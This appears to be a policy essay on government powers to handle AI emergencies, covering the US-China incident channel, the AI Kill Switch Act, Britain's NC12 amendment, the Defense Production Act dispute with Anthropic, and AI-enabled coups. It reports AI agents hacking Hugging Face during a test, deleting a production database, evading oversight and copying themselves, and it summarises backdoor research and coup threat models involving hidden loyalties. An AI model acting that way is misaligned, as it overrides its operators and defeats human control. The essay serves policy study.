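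Some governments feared that the standing authority Secretary-General António Guterres sought to convene an emergency platform would let an unelected official decide what counted as a global emergency. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, leaves out the platform. It affirms the secretary-general's role in bringing states together, asks him to consider ways to improve the UN's response within his existing authority, and stresses the consent of the countries affected. Member states have not since granted the authority Guterres asked for. The UN has also been cutting posts because several large contributors pay late or not in full.

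The loss may be small, because a secretary-general can already invite governments to a meeting. Advance authority would mainly have saved time and avoided arguments about whether to meet, which can matter in the first days of a pandemic.

### Why great powers hold back

Nathan Alexander Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, asked why states so seldom treat threats to humanity as security threats. He built on the Copenhagen School's idea of securitisation, and used Buzan and Wæver's term "macrosecuritisation" for cases where humanity is what needs protection.

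Sears argued that macrosecuritisation needs agreement among the great powers, and that rivalry usually prevents it. Each power sees a dangerous technology partly as protection against the others. The claim that the weapon threatens everyone then tends to lose to the claim that the nation will be defenceless without it. The Baruch Plan fits this account well. The American and Soviet governments both said that atomic war could destroy civilisation, but each was more afraid of the other having the bomb alone.

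During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that had eradicated smallpox by 1980. Neither gained an advantage from letting the disease circulate. But according to Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, the Soviet Union was also secretly preparing the virus for use as a weapon. Great powers seem most willing to share authority over a danger that helps none of them. That would make shared control of AI harder to achieve, because governments expect AI to bring them wealth and military strength.

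### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. In the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while Beijing calls it AI.

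The planned US-China channel for AI incidents gives neither side power over the other. It might still have been useful in July 2026, when hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

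Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can only pass on warnings it receives. The two would then need a common threshold for alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Governments have settled such details before, in a treaty adopted five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It requires a state to report a nuclear accident at once if radiation could affect another country, and to say where and when the accident happened.

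An AI incident is harder to define. Other countries can eventually detect a radioactive cloud, as Sweden did in 1986, but a company might be the only one to know that its AI system had escaped control. A full report could also reveal a weakness that the other country's hackers could exploit. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

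Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding did not appear in any written statement. Trump also told an interviewer that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards on AI but "didn't get into definitions".

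The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had earlier said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The talks take place within the two countries' trade consultations, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, but preparations for the dialogue continued.

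## Powers to shut down AI systems in an emergency

A warning about an AI incident, whether from Beijing or from a company, is of little use to a government that cannot stop the system. A shutdown power lets a government order an AI developer or data centre to restrict or stop a system. Legislators in the United States and Britain proposed such powers in 2026. Neither proposal had become law by late November, but governments already had some ways to stop an AI system.

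### What existing law allows

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 does not mention AI, but its broad definition of an emergency could cover an AI incident. Qualifying harms include deaths, damage to property, and disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services. An AI system that was disabling hospital computers across the country, or was about to, would probably qualify. Ministers could then make emergency regulations ordering a British data centre to switch off, provided the need was urgent, existing laws were too slow or too weak, and the regulations were proportionate.

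Parliament has seven days to approve the regulations, which last 30 days at most, and it can amend or cancel them. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, but they need Parliament's approval again.

The act gives ministers legal authority, but it does not provide equipment or require data centres to have a way of isolating one AI system from everything else in the building. Ministers relied on other laws even for COVID-19, so the pandemic did not properly test the emergency regulations.

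Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can act against a dangerous AI model without declaring an emergency, much as a regulator would act against a faulty product. It can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses, with a maximum of 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The restrictions have no automatic end date.

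This procedure suits a slow danger better than an attack in progress, because the Commission would normally evaluate the model and talk to the company first. The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a system that escapes during its developer's own tests.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a law written for another purpose to issue an export control directive, which led to the shutdown of the two most powerful models made by Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The government had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. In *AI is already too powerful*, Ted Lieu (2026), a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, objects that the department had to improvise with a trade law under which the only options were inaction or a shutdown with worldwide effects.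 He argues that governments should not be inventing procedure during an emergency.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a company that received an order under the bill would carry it out itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

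Lieu's office published a draft dated 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary on a website that tracks legislation, gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties for the bill. The draft covers a company if it meets three conditions:

- It runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
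- It offers that system to others, for example through a website.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Read literally, the revenue condition would exclude the newest models from the act until at least the January after their release, because they earned nothing the year before. Officials could avoid this by treating a company's successive models as one technology. The draft also requires the homeland security secretary to update the definitions every year, but that would have to happen before an emergency.

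Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down altogether. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The draft lists four kinds:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
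3. Concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from the tools that monitor it or shut it down.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

None of these counts during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

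Under the draft, unintended behaviour is the only kind of loss of control that must cause harm before it counts. Lieu describes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a fault. Jack Miller, whose firm HelmGuard monitors AI agents, gives smaller examples in *Cyber security*, where he writes that the firm's own agents changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews. If the systems behind these agents were large enough, many such episodes could count as a loss of control. The main protection against an excessive response is that any order must be proportionate.

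### Orders, appeals and fines

The homeland security secretary would act through the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. If the homeland security secretary determined that a covered incident "has occurred", he could order the company to take action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users where it could. Officials could inspect the company's premises to check that it had complied.

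A company that objects has two routes:

- **Reconsideration.** It can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of the order. The secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force meanwhile.
- **Court review.** It can petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The company has 60 days to file its challenge, but the court could take much longer to rule. The draft does not specify a test for the judges to apply. They would probably use the ordinary test for agency decisions, which is whether officials acted arbitrarily or without reasonable support in the evidence.

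The secretary must report to Congress after giving an order, but the draft sets no deadline for the report, gives Congress no vote, and sets no expiry date for orders. Confidential information that a company submits is exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public might learn little about why officials shut a system down.

A company that disobeys an emergency order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. The larger fine would ruin a company that only just meets the revenue condition, since it earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. A company that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to obey. The attorney general could also ask a court to compel it to obey, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

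### Britain's amendment NC12

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a British shutdown power with help from ControlAI, which campaigns about the dangers of superintelligent AI. He warned that such an AI could do as much harm as a nuclear strike if it were beyond human control, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) gives the text of his proposal, NC12. The proposal would have added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect the computer systems of essential services. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives.

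NC12 would have allowed regulations that let a minister shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a failure or breach of important computer systems, and that this posed a "catastrophic risk". The amendment defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life, so the definition covers catastrophes far short of extinction.

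| | AI Kill Switch Act, July draft | Amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | An AI system has contributed to a breach or failure that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of state |
| Report to legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, with a debate in each house if possible |
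| Review | Request to the secretary within 48 hours; petition to an appeals court within 60 days | High Court, if officials use the enforcement powers |
| Expiry | None | None |

Under NC12, if an operator disobeyed a shutdown direction and officials came to switch off its systems, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the officials' requirements or award compensation. The amendment does not expressly give the operator the same right against the original direction. British courts can normally review a minister's decision anyway, but they do not usually award compensation for an unlawful one.

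NC12 has a better trigger than the American draft. It would let a minister act before a catastrophe, but only after a system had failed or an intruder had got in. It also requires "reasonable grounds", the phrase that allowed Canadian judges to test the evidence behind the 2022 emergency. The American draft requires only that the secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred, although its list of incidents gives judges something definite to check.

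In both proposals, the official who decides that there is an emergency also gives the shutdown order, an arrangement that Clinton Rossiter warned against. The risk is smaller here than with most emergency powers, because switching off an AI system does not allow a minister to detain critics or make laws. The closest precedent is probably the order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

The lack of an expiry date is harder to judge. Most emergency measures should expire automatically, but a dangerous system could start again if officials forgot to renew a shutdown order. NC12 partly addresses this risk by requiring a data centre to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it reopens. A better rule might make each order lapse after two weeks unless officials present fresh evidence, perhaps with a higher standard at each renewal, as in Ackerman's escalator.

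### The British government's response

The Commons debated the bill on 16 June and sent it to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that by early September, some members of the Lords were calling for emergency powers that included an AI kill switch. The government rejected the idea.

On 12 October the UK government announced measures of its own. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), officials would explore changes to the bill to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. They would also consider how companies should report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement included no new regulatory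 power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents occur and stop them from happening again. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Critics disagreed about whether the clause went too far or not far enough. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller thinks it does too little. He says it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but many businesses never had any oversight in the first place. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for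 an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

MPs debated the bill again in late November, with this clause added. A power to collect information could help officials design a shutdown power later, or show that they do not need one. In the meantime, a minister who wanted to stop an AI system in a British emergency would probably have to use the Civil Contingencies Act.

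In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments linked to statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Lord Birt wanted a single cyber regulator that could recommend bringing new sectors under the rules. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government opposed a single regulator. Either proposal might have helped in an AI emergency, because a minister who must decide within an hour needs advice from people who already understand the system.

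### Testing the American bill on two incidents

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, claims that the bill addresses the problems caused by the June directive that took Anthropic's models offline and the July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. It is doubtful whether the July draft would have allowed an emergency order in either case.

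The Commerce Department acted in June because it feared what Anthropic's models might do. Under the draft, the homeland security secretary could not have issued an emergency order on that fear alone, because an incident must already have occurred. The draft does call for the secretary to consider preventive steps, such as slowing a system down, when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. But this provision is in the rules on which technical abilities a company must maintain, not in the section on emergency orders.

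Suppose the bill had already been law in the Hugging Face case, and the secretary had issued an order on the day OpenAI told the public. The dates of the actual events come mainly from OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, and the date of the company's announcement comes from PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

| Date | What happened | What the bill would have added |
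|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, since no official knew the cause |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Nothing, unless officials could identify the AI system |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | The 15 days for reporting begin |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | The secretary issues an order |
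| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduced their bill | Last day for OpenAI to request reconsideration |
| 28 July | | Last day for the secretary to answer a request made on 23 July |
| 4 August | | Last day for OpenAI to report the incident |
| 19 September | | Last day to petition the appeals court |

The order would have come eight days after the attack ended. If OpenAI had said nothing until the reporting deadline, the order could have come more than three weeks after it ended. States must notify the World Health Organization of an unusual outbreak within 24 hours, and there is no obvious reason to give an AI company 15 days to report that its system has broken into another company.

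The secretary might also have had no power to issue the order, because the breach began in a test. OpenAI said it happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The draft excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment. The secretary could argue that this exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out and entered another company's computers. OpenAI could reply that the test was still running and that the draft also excludes "other structured testing", a term it does not define.

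One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The second raises another difficulty because an unreleased model has no outside users or revenue and therefore fails two of the three conditions for coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out the problems with testing and unreleased models.

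Legislators had a good reason to exclude tests. Developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and they would do this less if every time they succeeded, the government could issue an order. The exclusion could protect that work but end as soon as a system affects any computer or person outside the test. Congress would also need to cover unreleased models, since these include the newest ones, which companies are still testing internally.

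Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would let the government act before an incident occurs. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This trigger fits the June case better, but it again raises the difficulty of deciding when an uncertain danger is imminent. A law could combine the two triggers, allowing a brief restriction after a warning sign and a longer one after an actual incident.

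### Would a shutdown order work?

Even a well-drafted order has limited reach, because British hospitals and companies also use AI systems that run in other countries, and NC12 applied to data centres in Britain. A minister could tell hospitals to disconnect from a foreign system, but that would not stop the system from attacking them. Kelly reports the objection that a kill switch solves only half the problem unless British firms also rely less on foreign technology. In June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a government strategy on that reliance, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

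The United States is better placed to shut down AI systems because many of the leading developers are American. Its government would still need help from other countries to stop a system that is running abroad, and so far it has agreed with China only to exchange warnings.

Copies of a model are a problem for shutdown powers everywhere, because an order to the developer would not affect them. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anybody with enough computing power can then run, and a thief might copy weights that a company keeps private. Lieu would begin with the systems already causing trouble. He said in August that advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private, were the ones hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). This is a sensible place to start, but it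 will become a weaker answer as published models improve.

A system might even make the copies itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, says that in controlled tests advanced models have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. He offers this as an argument for the bill, and it is a good reason to want an off switch. But it also suggests that the switch could fail in the case its supporters fear most, because shutting down the original system would not stop copies it had already made.

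A shutdown can also cause an emergency. If hospitals use an AI system to schedule operations or a power company uses it to balance the grid, switching it off without warning could do more damage than the fault that prompted the shutdown. The American draft would require officials to consider this risk when they write the rules, and to consider making companies move users to a backup or an earlier version. A backup would help only if it did not share the fault. NC12 would have let a minister close a whole data centre, which might also hold medical records or run payroll systems that have nothing to do with AI.

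The emergency power may also be too slow. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are used to handling. An American secretary would have to learn of the incident, decide what kind it was and consult two other officials before giving an order. The sponsors' best reply is that much of the bill's benefit does not depend on an order. If a company has to keep a working switch, its engineers can use it as soon as they see something wrong. The case for requiring a switch is stronger than the case for the emergency power, and Congress could pass that requirement separately.

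### Misuse, neglect and false confidence

Governments might use a shutdown power against companies they dislike. Since the American draft counts any unintended goal as a loss of control, officials could probably find an incident at almost any large AI company. A company whose chatbot had embarrassed the president might give in to a private threat of a shutdown, because it would lose customers every day while it waited for a court. An expiry date, a prompt report to Congress and a minimum level of harm would make such abuse harder.

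But a president who wanted to punish an AI company already has other ways to do it. The Commerce Department needed no new law to act against Anthropic's models, and presidents can also use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production, or the emergency economic powers behind the 2025 tariffs. Lieu argues that a specific statute with graduated steps would be better than these improvised measures. He is right if officials use the new law in place of the old ones, but his bill does not require them to, so a president could choose whichever law had the weakest limits.

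Officials might also fail to use the power when they should. On 14 September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports. Under the draft, only the homeland security secretary, who works for the president, can issue an order. A court can review an order he has issued, but the draft has no procedure for challenging his failure to issue one.

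Lieu compares his bill to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison works well for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but less well for a system that hides what it is doing because, unlike a defective car, it can conceal the problem from inspectors.

Having a switch could also make people overconfident. "Brakes are what let cars go fast," Lieu writes. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects developers with good control systems to release products faster and in areas where mistakes do more harm. That is a benefit if the switch works, but if it fails against copied weights or a system that evades monitoring, the country will have taken greater risks by relying on it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who supports the bill, called it a great step but said that the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI needs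 more work.

The sponsors often cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The poll is weaker evidence that voters want the homeland security secretary to decide when a company must shut a system down.

### Preparing for an AI emergency

Sobel's amendment would have required more preparation than the American draft. Data centres that train or run AI systems would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up secure channels to the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. Failure to comply would have been an offence. The minister would also have had to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency, including systems able to escape human oversight.

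Exercises can reveal problems that the drafters of a statute could not foresee. Operators might learn that the only engineer who can isolate a system is asleep in another time zone, or that a hospital stops admitting patients when the AI system goes down. Operators also need the secure channel to check that an order is real, as missile crews do, because someone who could forge a minister's order could close a data centre without hacking it.

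The American draft leaves more of this to later rules. It gives the department 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down and requires officials to verify that a company has obeyed an order, but it does not require rehearsals. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute develop ways to find AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Officials would need to know whose agent it is before they could shut it down.

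Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have started work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Information about near misses would help with this work. Miller says HelmGuard's defences stopped one of its agents when it tried to take secrets from the company's live systems. He writes that the British bill would let companies choose whether to report a near miss like this. Polo adds that any duty to report might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an incident, not to the companies that built the AI.

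### The American bill's prospects

On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It had gained 12 cosponsors by 19 October, only two of them Republicans. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be in a stronger position to promote it, because House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

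Part of the difficulty is a disagreement over how far states can regulate AI developers. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts national rules only as a minimum that states can exceed. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found no accompanying bill text.

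## Governments taking control of AI in an emergency

A government that can order a company to switch off an AI system may also want the power to take control of that system. The American military already uses AI to analyse intelligence and plan operations, and a government at war might want the best systems on its own terms. The United States has an old law for directing industry in a crisis, and in February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic.

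### The Defense Production Act

President Harry Truman signed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could make private companies produce war supplies. A president can use most of the act's powers without declaring an emergency, as long as they are used for "national defense" as the act defines it.

| Power | What officials can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
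| Priority orders | Make a company fill a government order before other customers' orders | Ventilators from General Motors in 2020 |
| Allocation | Decide who gets a scarce material, service or facility | Keeping medical masks in the country in April 2020 |
| Information demands | Require reports and inspect records and premises | Surveys of defence suppliers |

The act once let the president requisition property too, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953.

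Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, describes how the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence grew from military and atomic energy programmes in 1950 to include energy production in 1980, preparation for natural disasters in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001. President Joe Biden used the act in 2022 to relieve a shortage of baby formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties now use the act to subsidise favoured industries.

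Defenders can reply that Congress itself widened the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" and has to keep renewing the act, but the need for renewal doesn't fully constrain the president. Congress let the act lapse in September 1990, a few months before the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush replaced some of its provisions by executive order.

### From reports to control of a model

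In October 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to order developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government how they trained and protected the models and what their safety tests found. By January 2024, the companies were about to start reporting test results, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024).

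Mehra argues that President Joe Biden's executive order on AI exceeded his authority under the Defense Production Act. The act lets officials collect information to administer it or to study what industry can produce, but Biden also wanted to reduce fraud, discrimination and other harms that had little to do with production. Mehra concedes that the act's wording gave Biden a plausible basis for the order, and its definition of critical infrastructure does include computer systems. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

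Forcing a company to supply a model on terms it rejects would go much further. The rules for priority orders let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, or who wants something it does not sell. An AI company could argue that its usage limits are regular terms, and that a model retrained to drop its restrictions is a product it does not sell. The government could answer that the allocation clause is broader, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

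The company probably has the stronger case on retraining, which is more like ordering a carmaker to design a new vehicle than ordering it to fill the army's orders first. It could also argue that the First Amendment protects its decisions about how a model should answer. The arguments over access to an existing model are more evenly balanced. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 suggests that some justices would want clearer wording from Congress before reading such a large power into the act.

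### The Pentagon's demand

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of them, those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

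Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth thought no supplier should have a veto over lawful military decisions. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

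Anthropic refused, and about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, but he never used the Defense Production Act.

Rita Lin, the California judge, thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. But a supplier can be both if the military depends on a product that might refuse to work.

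### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California under one statute and in Washington under the other, and got opposite results.

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
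| Failure to give notice first | Unconstitutional, since officials showed no urgency | Harmless |
| Result | A permanent injunction against the measures | The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals judges were applying a broader statute than Lin had. They did not say that she had misread hers. They asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and pointed to evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)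 reports that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this statute also required malicious intent.

Nobody had declared an emergency, but urgency mattered in both courts. Lin accepted that officials may sometimes act first and hold a hearing later, for example to freeze a terrorist group's money before it can move. She found no such urgency here, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. But the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

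The Pentagon's conduct weakens its claim of urgency. It gave itself six months to stop using Claude, and on 4 March, the day after the designation, a senior official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government could fairly reply that an army cannot immediately stop using a tool it relies on. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with Lin that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, but says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

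In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

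Whoever wins, one company's refusal does little to limit a government that can buy from others. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies on its classified systems. A supplier also loses most of its influence once it delivers the model. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, and cannot alter or shut down a model the military has installed.

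### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Governments have always needed people to carry out emergency orders, and those people can refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants refused his instructions, the central bank would not give him money, and workers went on a general strike. He gave up after four days. In Seoul in 2024, some soldiers carried out their orders slowly, which gave legislators time to vote.

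Refusal does not always protect a constitution. Most of the German army's commanders had also refused to defend the elected government against Kapp, so it had to flee. And many people do obey, as the German police did when they made the mass arrests of 1933. Still, a leader who plans to break the law has to wonder how many people will go along with it.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this uncertainty. They have in mind systems that match or surpass human experts, and they describe three ways in which such systems could help a small group seize power:

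- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally, even when he orders something illegal.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone at an AI company could secretly build in loyalty to himself. The system would behave normally until the moment he needed it, and could pass the loyalty on to systems it helped to design.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or weapons design.

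There is some experimental evidence that hidden loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, the researchers planted this trigger themselves, and responding to it is far simpler than recognising when to act in a coup.

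None of these routes requires a declared emergency, but a declaration could help at each stage. Before a coup, it could justify buying military AI quickly and skipping the tests that might expose a hidden loyalty. Secrecy rules could deny the legislature and the courts access to the best systems. During the coup, an emergency decree could make illegal orders look legal. The loyal systems would still be in place after the emergency expired, which makes lock-in more likely than under a ruler who depends on an army.

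### How many people can AI replace?

Replacing everyone with machines would be hard. Drones can kill people, but they are much worse at searching a building, arresting 190 legislators unharmed or guarding ministries for months. They also need mechanics, ammunition and electricity, and data centres need staff who could walk out. A leader would probably need years to replace his army with machines, and officers would notice.

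A plotter can raise the odds of success by replacing only some of the people involved with AI. Suppose a plot depends on 100 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing in a way that ruins it. The chance that none of them does so is about 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰). If AI systems that never refuse do the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰).

These numbers are invented, and real people do not decide independently. Soldiers watch one another, so one refusal can lead to many, or no one may refuse. The example still shows why the danger could grow long before machines can do every job. It would grow fastest where a few people do work that AI already does well, such as searching intercepted messages for a government's opponents.

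### Safeguards and objections

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and independent experts to check them for hidden loyalties. They propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that legislatures and courts have capable systems too, and that no single person control enough military AI to seize power.

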